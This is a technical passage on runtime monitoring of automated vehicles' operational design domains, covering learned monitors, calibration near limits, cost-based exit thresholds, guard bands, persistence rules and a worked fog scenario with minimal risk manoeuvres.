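With thresholds of 5% and 30%, the model without a trend would give no warning five seconds ahead, while the model with a trend would give a critical warning. Ten seconds matters because it is the usual handover time under UN Regulation No. 157.

Even a good model of trends can't forecast everything. Ríos Insua and colleagues simulate a car on a road divided into cells, some of which contain puddles. The car's ODD excludes crossing a puddle at the system's top speed. The car can detect a puddle one cell ahead, and it learns how often one kind of cell follows another. An alarm goes off if the probability of a puddle two or three cells ahead exceeds 25%. In the simulation, a puddle follows another puddle 40% of the time but follows a clear cell only 5% of the time. Once the car has learned these rates, it can forecast a second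 puddle but not the first. Past readings are also little help in forecasting a fog bank beyond the next hill, so the vehicle needs off-board information for that.

Ríos Insua and colleagues also propose a warning when a new reading was very unlikely according to the forecast. This can alert the vehicle to a sudden change it failed to predict, but only after the change has begun.

### Learning a monitor from examples

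All these methods require somebody to write down the limits. Torfah's *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* instead describes a framework that learns the monitor from the system's behaviour. The framework treats the system as a black box, so the developer doesn't have to analyse its neural networks. It defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the system doesn't endanger safety. The learned boundary can therefore differ from the one in the written specification.

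The monitor has to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD, using only a sequence of observations available while the system is running. The developer has more information during training. In a simulator, for example, the developer can see exactly when the car left its lane and use this to label the earlier observations.

The framework then improves the monitor through counterexample-guided refinement, which in outline works like this:

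1. The developer runs the system many times and labels the recorded observations.
2. A learning algorithm fits a monitor to them.
3. Further runs test whether the monitor's predictions agree with what the system does. This is called conformance testing.
4. Any run that the monitor gets wrong is a counterexample. The developer adds it to the training data and repeats the process.

More runs can't correct mistakes about exits that are unobservable with the system's sensors.

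*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents the same approach, also with a case study from autonomous driving. A case study can show whether refinement improves a monitor in the chosen scenarios, but not the monitor's miss rate on ordinary roads, where the mix of conditions is different.

In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans applies a variation of this framework to one driving scenario. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed is above a certain value. Cluitmans chose trees partly because they are easy to read and faster to train than neural networks.

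Simulation time is limited, so *EvoEye* (2026) searches for counterexamples more deliberately, using feedback from the current monitor to choose scenarios likely to expose its weaknesses. The paper argues that a monitor with fixed rules can't improve much by receiving more recordings. That is true of RTLola triggers, though an engineer can still use the recordings to correct a badly chosen limit.

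### Starting from hazards or from test results

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a possible failure, in their example a self-parking car failing to detect a pedestrian. They trace the possible causes in a fault tree and attach ODD attributes such as fog, lighting and speed to those causes. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

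They then add estimates of how complete the training data is and how uncertain the object detector is. They measure the detector's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts of its neural network switched off and comparing the outputs. While the car drives, the method uses current conditions as evidence to produce a confidence score for the detector.

Like an out-of-distribution score, this score doesn't measure domain membership, but it may reveal that the written ODD is too generous.

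The conversion from fault tree to network can also misestimate the probability of a hazard that requires two events, because it multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. In the storm example, this would give 0.01% for poor visibility and low grip together, but the true figure is 0.64%. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence correctly if the developer adds the storm as a common cause of both.

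Experts supply the network's initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. Sun's University of Waterloo thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, relies more on testing. Sun specifies the ODD quantitatively, measures how often the system fails in known test conditions, and uses these results as the starting probabilities for a Bayesian monitor on the road. A reviewer can check a starting probability against the test records, which is much harder to do with an expert's judgment.

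Test results give only an uncertain initial estimate of the failure rate in conditions that developers rarely test. Suppose a system has passed five tests in dense fog without a failure. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the expected rate is now 1 in 7, or about 14%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 39%. A monitor that uses only the 14% figure leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having so few tests.

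### Calibration near the boundary

Every probabilistic monitor has to be calibrated. In a calibrated monitor, of all the moments to which it assigns a 90% probability of being inside, the vehicle really is inside in 90%. Calibration across all driving can hide large errors near the boundary of the ODD, as these invented figures show for 100,000 moments of driving:

| Conditions | Moments | Average estimated probability of being inside | Share actually inside |
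|---|---|---|---|
| Far from any limit | 99,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Near a limit | 1,000 | 90% | 60% |
| All driving | 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% |

The monitor's probability estimates are off by only 0.3 percentage points overall, but by 30 points near a limit of the ODD, where 80% of the moments outside the ODD occur. A developer should therefore report calibration separately for conditions close to each limit.

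This requires labelled data from the conditions in which such data are scarcest. A thousand moments recorded over five foggy mornings may represent only five independent cases. The labels are also least reliable in these conditions. If the true visibility is 155 metres and the limit is 150, a reference instrument with a typical error of 10 metres will wrongly put visibility below the limit about 31% of the time.

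Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine the limits of their ODD from simulated drives, and some of the rules they print are strange. Above about 57 km/h in heavy rain, the rules put the car inside its ODD if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside if it is higher. The paper's list of attributes gives fog as visibility in metres, so these rules would permit dense fog and forbid clearer air. Read literally, two other rules put a car travelling at 60 km/h without rain both inside and outside its ODD. The simulator may use a different fog scale, and the printed rules may leave out some of the tree's conditions. A developer can at least see such a problem in a decision tree, but might miss it in a neural network. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate their confidence score in the driving simulator CARLA, but report no figures for its accuracy or calibration.

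Searching for difficult scenarios, as *EvoEye* does, produces more data near the boundary, but the training data then contain many more exits than ordinary driving does. A monitor trained on them will overestimate the probability of an exit unless the developer corrects for this. Suppose half the training examples are outside the ODD, but only one moment in 200 is outside on the road. If the uncorrected monitor calculates a 50% probability of being outside, the correct probability is 0.5%. In a valley where fog puts the vehicle outside for one moment in five, the correct probability for the same sensor data is 20%. A single correction for the whole fleet would make the monitor miss more exits in the valley, so the developer needs to know how common exits are in each region and season.

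When these rates are uncertain, the monitor can use a range for each. Torfah contrasts models that use single probabilities with models that use intervals. If the share of time outside could be anywhere between 0.5% and 20%, the same sensor data give a probability of being inside of between 80% and 99.5%. More recordings from the valley would narrow this range, but until the developer has them, the monitor should report the whole range.

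## Deciding what to do when domain membership is uncertain

A monitor may report that the probability of being outside the ODD is between 0.5% and 20%. The vehicle still has to continue or leave automated operation, and either choice can be a mistake.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD, C_stay the cost of wrongly staying and C_exit the cost of wrongly leaving. The vehicle should leave when the expected cost of staying is higher:

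p × C_stay > (1 − p) × C_exit

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_exit / (C_exit + C_stay)

If wrongly staying is 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly leaving, the vehicle should leave when the probability that it is outside its domain exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The range from 0.5% to 20% lies entirely above this threshold, so the vehicle should leave without waiting for a better estimate. If the range were 0.01% to 1%, the decision would depend on which end was closer to the truth.

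The threshold is deliberately set so low that most exits will be unnecessary. When p is exactly at the threshold, the vehicle is inside its ODD in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

The relative harm of wrongly staying engaged and wrongly disengaging depends on why the vehicle might be outside its ODD. For a traffic-jam feature whose jam has cleared, wrongly staying engaged might be only twice as harmful as wrongly disengaging, which gives a threshold of 33%. A single value of p for the whole ODD doesn't show why the vehicle might be outside, so the monitor should also report a separate probability for each attribute.

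C_stay also depends on how long the vehicle would drive before the next check. Waiting for one more reading is often acceptable when the monitor checks every second, but with a check every minute, a car at 100 km/h would travel another 1.7 kilometres first.

### Treating unknown as outside

The cost rule depends on a reliable estimate of p, and very small probabilities are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1% in light fog, the developer would need about 3,000 independent cases of such fog with no exits from the domain.

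A stricter rule avoids the problem by treating an unknown condition as outside the domain. The vehicle may drive only while the monitor can establish that every condition holds, regardless of the estimated probability that the vehicle is inside the domain. This makes sense for rare weather, missing measurements and conditions unlike those in the tests. It adds little for attributes such as speed, where measurement errors are small and well known.

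The developer has to state how far ahead the rule applies. If the vehicle had to confirm there was no fog over the next hill, it could hardly drive anywhere without off-board information.

One way to build the rule is with a guard band, a margin between the limit in the ODD and the limit that the monitor enforces. For a minimum value such as visibility,

enforced limit = ODD limit + error margin + rT,

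where r is the fastest decline the developer expects and T is the time the vehicle needs to respond. Suppose the ODD requires 150 metres, the measurement has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the developer allows three standard deviations. If visibility can fall by 1 metre per second and the response takes 15 seconds, the enforced limit is 150 + 30 + 15, or 195 metres.

Measurements also need expiry times. At the same rate of decline, a reading of 255 metres, which is 60 metres above the enforced limit, remains valid for 60 seconds, and a reading of 205 metres for 10 seconds. If no new reading arrives before the last one expires, visibility becomes unknown and the vehicle has to leave.

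Both calculations assume that visibility falls gradually. A car that drives into a fog bank can lose 100 metres of visibility in a few seconds, and a guard band wide enough for that would rule out most driving.

The limits for starting can be stricter than those for continuing, because refusing to start does less harm than interrupting a journey. If it does a tenth of the harm, the threshold for p falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. The developer might require 250 metres of visibility before the feature switches on, but let it continue down to 195 metres.

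### The price of false exits

Suppose a monitor checks the ODD once a minute and reports a false exit in 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in an hour is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ = 5.8%,

so false exits interrupt about 6% of driving hours. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, makes 1.8 million checks and has 1,800 false exits a day. If each takes a vehicle out of service for 20 minutes, the fleet loses 600 of its 30,000 driving hours, or 2%.

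The lost hours may be a smaller problem than the stop or handover that every false exit causes. To limit each vehicle to one false exit a year, the developer would have to reduce the error rate from one in 1,000 checks to about one in 219,000.

More frequent checks make false exits, in which the system wrongly determines that the vehicle has left its domain, more likely over a given period. If each check had a 0.1% chance of producing a false exit and the system made one independent check per second, 97% of driving hours would include at least one.

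### Waiting for confirmation

Developers can remove many false exits with a persistence rule, which makes the vehicle act only if the evidence of an exit lasts. The table assumes one reading per second, independent errors, and a 1% chance that a reading wrongly indicates an exit. The delays are averages, measured from the moment the vehicle leaves its ODD, and depend on how often a single reading detects the exit.

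| Rule | False exits | Delay if each reading detects 90% | Delay if each reading detects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 36 an hour | 1.1 s | 1.7 s |
| Three in a row | One in 280 hours | 3.7 s | 9.1 s |
| Three of the last five | One in 48 hours | 3.3 s | 5.5 s |

Requiring three readings in a row works well with the better detector. With the weaker one, failed readings restart the count and add more than seven seconds of delay on average, or about 200 metres at 100 km/h. Requiring three of the last five readings is a reasonable compromise, though it allows about six times as many false exits as requiring three in a row. The developer has to include the delay in T, so a longer persistence rule also needs a wider guard band.

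Persistence helps only against brief errors. If glare disturbs the camera for five seconds, all five readings may be wrong, and the vehicle will leave anyway.

Conditions that hover around a limit can make a feature switch off repeatedly. If visibility drifts between 185 and 205 metres every minute, for example, a feature with a single limit of 195 metres would switch off and become available again each time. If it switches off at 195 metres but can't return until visibility reaches 250, it switches off only once. Raising the entry limit this way delays only the feature's return, whereas lowering the exit limit would delay the detection of real exits.

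Ríos Insua and colleagues use the same critical probability to decide whether the automated mode may start and whether it must end. If the estimated probability fluctuates around that value, their controller could ask the driver to take over and then permit automated driving again moments later. Using a lower critical probability for starting than for ending would prevent this.

### The risks of leaving

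A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous. *Automated vehicles* compares stopping on motorways with stopping on slower roads, and stopping in a lane with stopping on the shoulder. A car stopped in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because the traffic around it is moving much faster. Moving it again is also risky. A faulty car may swerve into the next lane, a remote operator may lose the connection, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move.

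Fog makes stopping in a live lane much more dangerous. A driver approaching at 100 km/h on a wet road, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a tyre-road friction coefficient of 0.5, needs about 120 metres to stop. If that driver first sees the stationary car at 120 metres, they can just stop in time. At 120 km/h, they would hit it at about 74 km/h.

Such risks change the threshold, because C_stay is the harm from driving on minus the harm from leaving in the same conditions. Suppose driving on in fog, outside the ODD, does 1,000 units of harm. A stop in a rest area does 1 unit of harm if it is unnecessary and barely more in fog, so the threshold is about 0.1%. A stop in a live lane might do 20 units of harm in clear air and 600 in fog. C_stay is then 400 and C_exit is 20, which raises the threshold to 20/420, or 4.8%. If p is 1%, the vehicle should stop in the rest area if it can reach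 it now, and otherwise continue slowly towards a safer place.

Braking in a straight line isn't a safe default either. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. In it, a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in its lane with another vehicle behind it, which could be unsafe under the simulation's assumptions.

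Records of such stops may be incomplete. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) notes that a vehicle may stop in its path either as a planned fallback or because its driving system has lost backup power and can't perform one. An investigator needs the vehicle's data to tell the two apart. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the UN text doesn't require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

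Handing control to a person avoids a stop only if that person is ready. In the simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues, an attentive driver needs one time step to respond, while a distracted driver needs three and doesn't notice puddles. Their controller estimates the driver's state partly from blinking. By their figures, if the probability that the driver is distracted is 15%, one reading of frequent blinking raises it to 55%.

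When the car is likely to leave its ODD, the controller compares the expected results of manual and automated driving. If manual driving is better, the controller asks the driver to take over. If automated driving is still better, perhaps because the driver is distracted, the controller makes an emergency stop, since the automated mode is about to reach its limits. Stopping is sensible if the car can do it safely, but in a live lane in fog, the car may have no good option.

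A storm can make a whole fleet leave its domain at once, because vehicles with the same software and limits tend to reach the threshold together. *Automated vehicles* warns that the shoulder may not have room for several of them. Thirty trucks that each need 25 metres would take up 750 metres. Leaving the domain therefore causes more problems when more vehicles do it together. An operator can reduce these problems by withdrawing vehicles in stages before the storm arrives, as Waymo has tried to do in its service pauses, and by reserving a stopping place for each one.

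### Stopping with the sensors that remain

The vehicle may have to leave its domain because a sensor has failed or been blinded by weather, so the exit manoeuvre can't depend on that sensor. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) distinguishes three possible tasks after a fault, each needing different equipment: normal driving, degraded driving and a minimal risk manoeuvre only. Its method checks the vehicle's sensing as a whole and then in each direction. A car that has lost its view to the rear right may keep most of its sensing but be unable to pull onto a right-hand shoulder safely.

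Brettin and colleagues show how remote driving can make this problem worse. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and a remote operator starts to drive it through. If the connection then fails, the operator loses control of the car, and the ADS isn't designed for the roadworks, so nothing on board can be relied on to stop it safely. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the vehicle can perform the minimal risk manoeuvre.

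*Automated vehicles* proposes a similar limit for automated driving. The ODD should probably exclude any road where a stop would be unacceptable, even if the ADS can drive on it. A long bridge with no shoulder might be an example. The developer gives up some routes, but the limit adds little to the monitor's work because the vehicle can check it against a map before setting off.

### Responses short of stopping

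Slowing down has a much smaller downside than stopping, so much less doubt about the road ahead is enough to justify it. In the simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues, for example, crossing a stretch of road at top speed is worth 0.1 units more than crossing it at the next speed down. A skid subtracts 10 units, and crossing a puddle at top speed causes one 95% of the time. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile once the probability of a puddle exceeds 0.1/(0.95 × 10), or about 1%.

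Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed a systematic way to choose such responses in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018). When part of the vehicle degrades, the system reduces the ODD to a restricted operational domain, the part in which the remaining equipment can still drive safely. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe its four components:

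1. Health monitors check the vehicle's systems.
2. A manager uses their results to work out the current restrictions.
3. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them.
4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, such as normal driving or an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a sensor fault reduces a car's detection range to 60 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from speeds up to 72 km/h. It can keep driving, but it may have to leave a motorway where that speed is dangerously low. Other faults restrict manoeuvres or routes. A car that can't detect traffic behind it might still drive straight across a junction but should not change lanes.

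In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell reports an implementation that shows the approach is workable but doesn't establish how often the system would choose the wrong restriction on public roads.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the vehicle needs both graded responses and a separate fallback. Tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, can take seconds, while some faults require a much faster reaction. Ferreira and Fallahi cite later work by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who connect ODD monitoring with degraded driving, and by Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault affects safety.

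A restricted operational domain is always part of the original ODD. If the ODD requires at least 150 metres of visibility at every speed, a car in thicker fog is outside it even at walking pace. Slowing down can keep the car within the ODD only if the developer has specified and validated a lower visibility limit for lower speeds.

In the patent application *Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness While Ensuring the Safety*, Koopman (2021) divides the ODD into smaller parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own safety envelope. The vehicle can then drive normally on a dry road and more cautiously on an icy one, instead of always following the limits needed for the worst conditions.

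Each division also adds a boundary that the monitor can miss. If the monitor can't determine which part of the domain the vehicle is in, the vehicle should follow the strictest limits of the parts it might be in. It can then often slow down instead of stopping.

### A fog case from first doubt to stop

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h. Its ODD requires 150 metres of visibility at that speed and 100 metres at speeds up to 60 km/h. Its visibility estimate may be up to 30 metres too high, and fog is reducing visibility by 1 metre per second.

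The taxi slows down when the estimate reaches 195 metres, the enforced limit from the earlier example. The developer sets the limit for leaving altogether at 160 metres, to allow 30 metres for error and 30 seconds for the response. The taxi leaves only after three readings in a row at or below 160 metres.

| Time | Estimated visibility | What the taxi does | Distance since first doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
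| 0 s | 205 m | Forecasts that it will reach 195 m in 10 seconds and stops overtaking | 0 m |
| 10 s | 195 m | Begins slowing at 1 m/s² | 278 m |
| 21 s | 184 m | Reaches 60 km/h | 525 m |
| 45 s | 160 m | Gets the first reading at the exit limit | 923 m |
| 47 s | 158 m | Confirms the exit, but is at the start of a 300-metre bridge with no shoulder | 956 m |
| 65 s | 140 m | Leaves the bridge and brakes at 2 m/s² onto the shoulder | 1,256 m |
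| 73 s | 132 m | Stops | 1,326 m |

If the estimate was 30 metres too high throughout, true visibility was 154 metres when the taxi reached 60 km/h and 102 metres when it stopped, so it never left its ODD. With no guard band, the taxi would have waited until the estimate reached 100 metres. True visibility could then have been 70 metres at the first reading and about 42 metres by the time the taxi stopped.

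The graded response also makes a false alarm less disruptive. If the fog had stopped thickening at an estimated visibility of 170 metres, the taxi would have continued at 60 km/h and taken eight minutes longer to cover the next 20 kilometres than it would have at 100 km/h.

A sudden fog bank leaves no time for these steps. At 100 km/h, the taxi needs about 110 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 4 m/s². If visibility drops to 80 metres, it can't stop in time for an obstacle at that distance, even if it detects everything within that range. Harder braking might help, but would increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

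After the stop, the taxi can't drive off just because visibility rises above 160 metres. *Automated vehicles* explains that EU rules require the vehicle's own checks or an operator to confirm that the cause has gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before driving resumes. *Automated vehicles* adds that an operator may leave a working car on the shoulder even after the weather clears, because rejoining fast traffic could be riskier than staying there.

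### Is the rule too strict or the domain too wide?

Operators can object that conservative rules make their service unusable. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that a maximally conservative design would limit mobility. At 1,800 false exits a day, passengers would lose confidence in the service, and some would go back to driving themselves, possibly in the same fog. The stops could also cause crashes that a more tolerant rule would have avoided.

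The opposing argument is that an ODD is too wide if the vehicle often can't tell whether it is inside. On this view, frequent exits show that the sensors can't verify much of the written ODD. Raising the threshold for leaving would reduce the exits, but the vehicle would still be driving in conditions it can't check. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% is justified only if wrongly staying is 99 times as bad as wrongly leaving, rather than about 1,000 times. An operator who wants the higher threshold should have to defend the lower ratio.

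The better choice often depends on how much harm each stop does. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a month, including 300 in fog close to the visibility limit, where uncertainty causes a stop every half hour. Excluding those hours from the ODD would remove 3% of the service hours and prevent 600 stops. This is worthwhile if a stop does more harm than losing half an hour of service, which seems likely once the operator counts stranded passengers, staff time and the risk of a collision.

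Narrowing the ODD works best when the vehicle can check the new limit before it sets off, for example with a fog forecast for the whole route. Moving the visibility limit from 150 to 200 metres would only move the uncertainty to 200 metres, where the monitor would need another guard band. The operator's objection is strongest to this kind of change, because any limit has doubtful cases near it. Better sensors and lower speed limits in doubtful conditions would reduce the number of stops without letting the vehicle drive where it can't confirm that it is inside its ODD.
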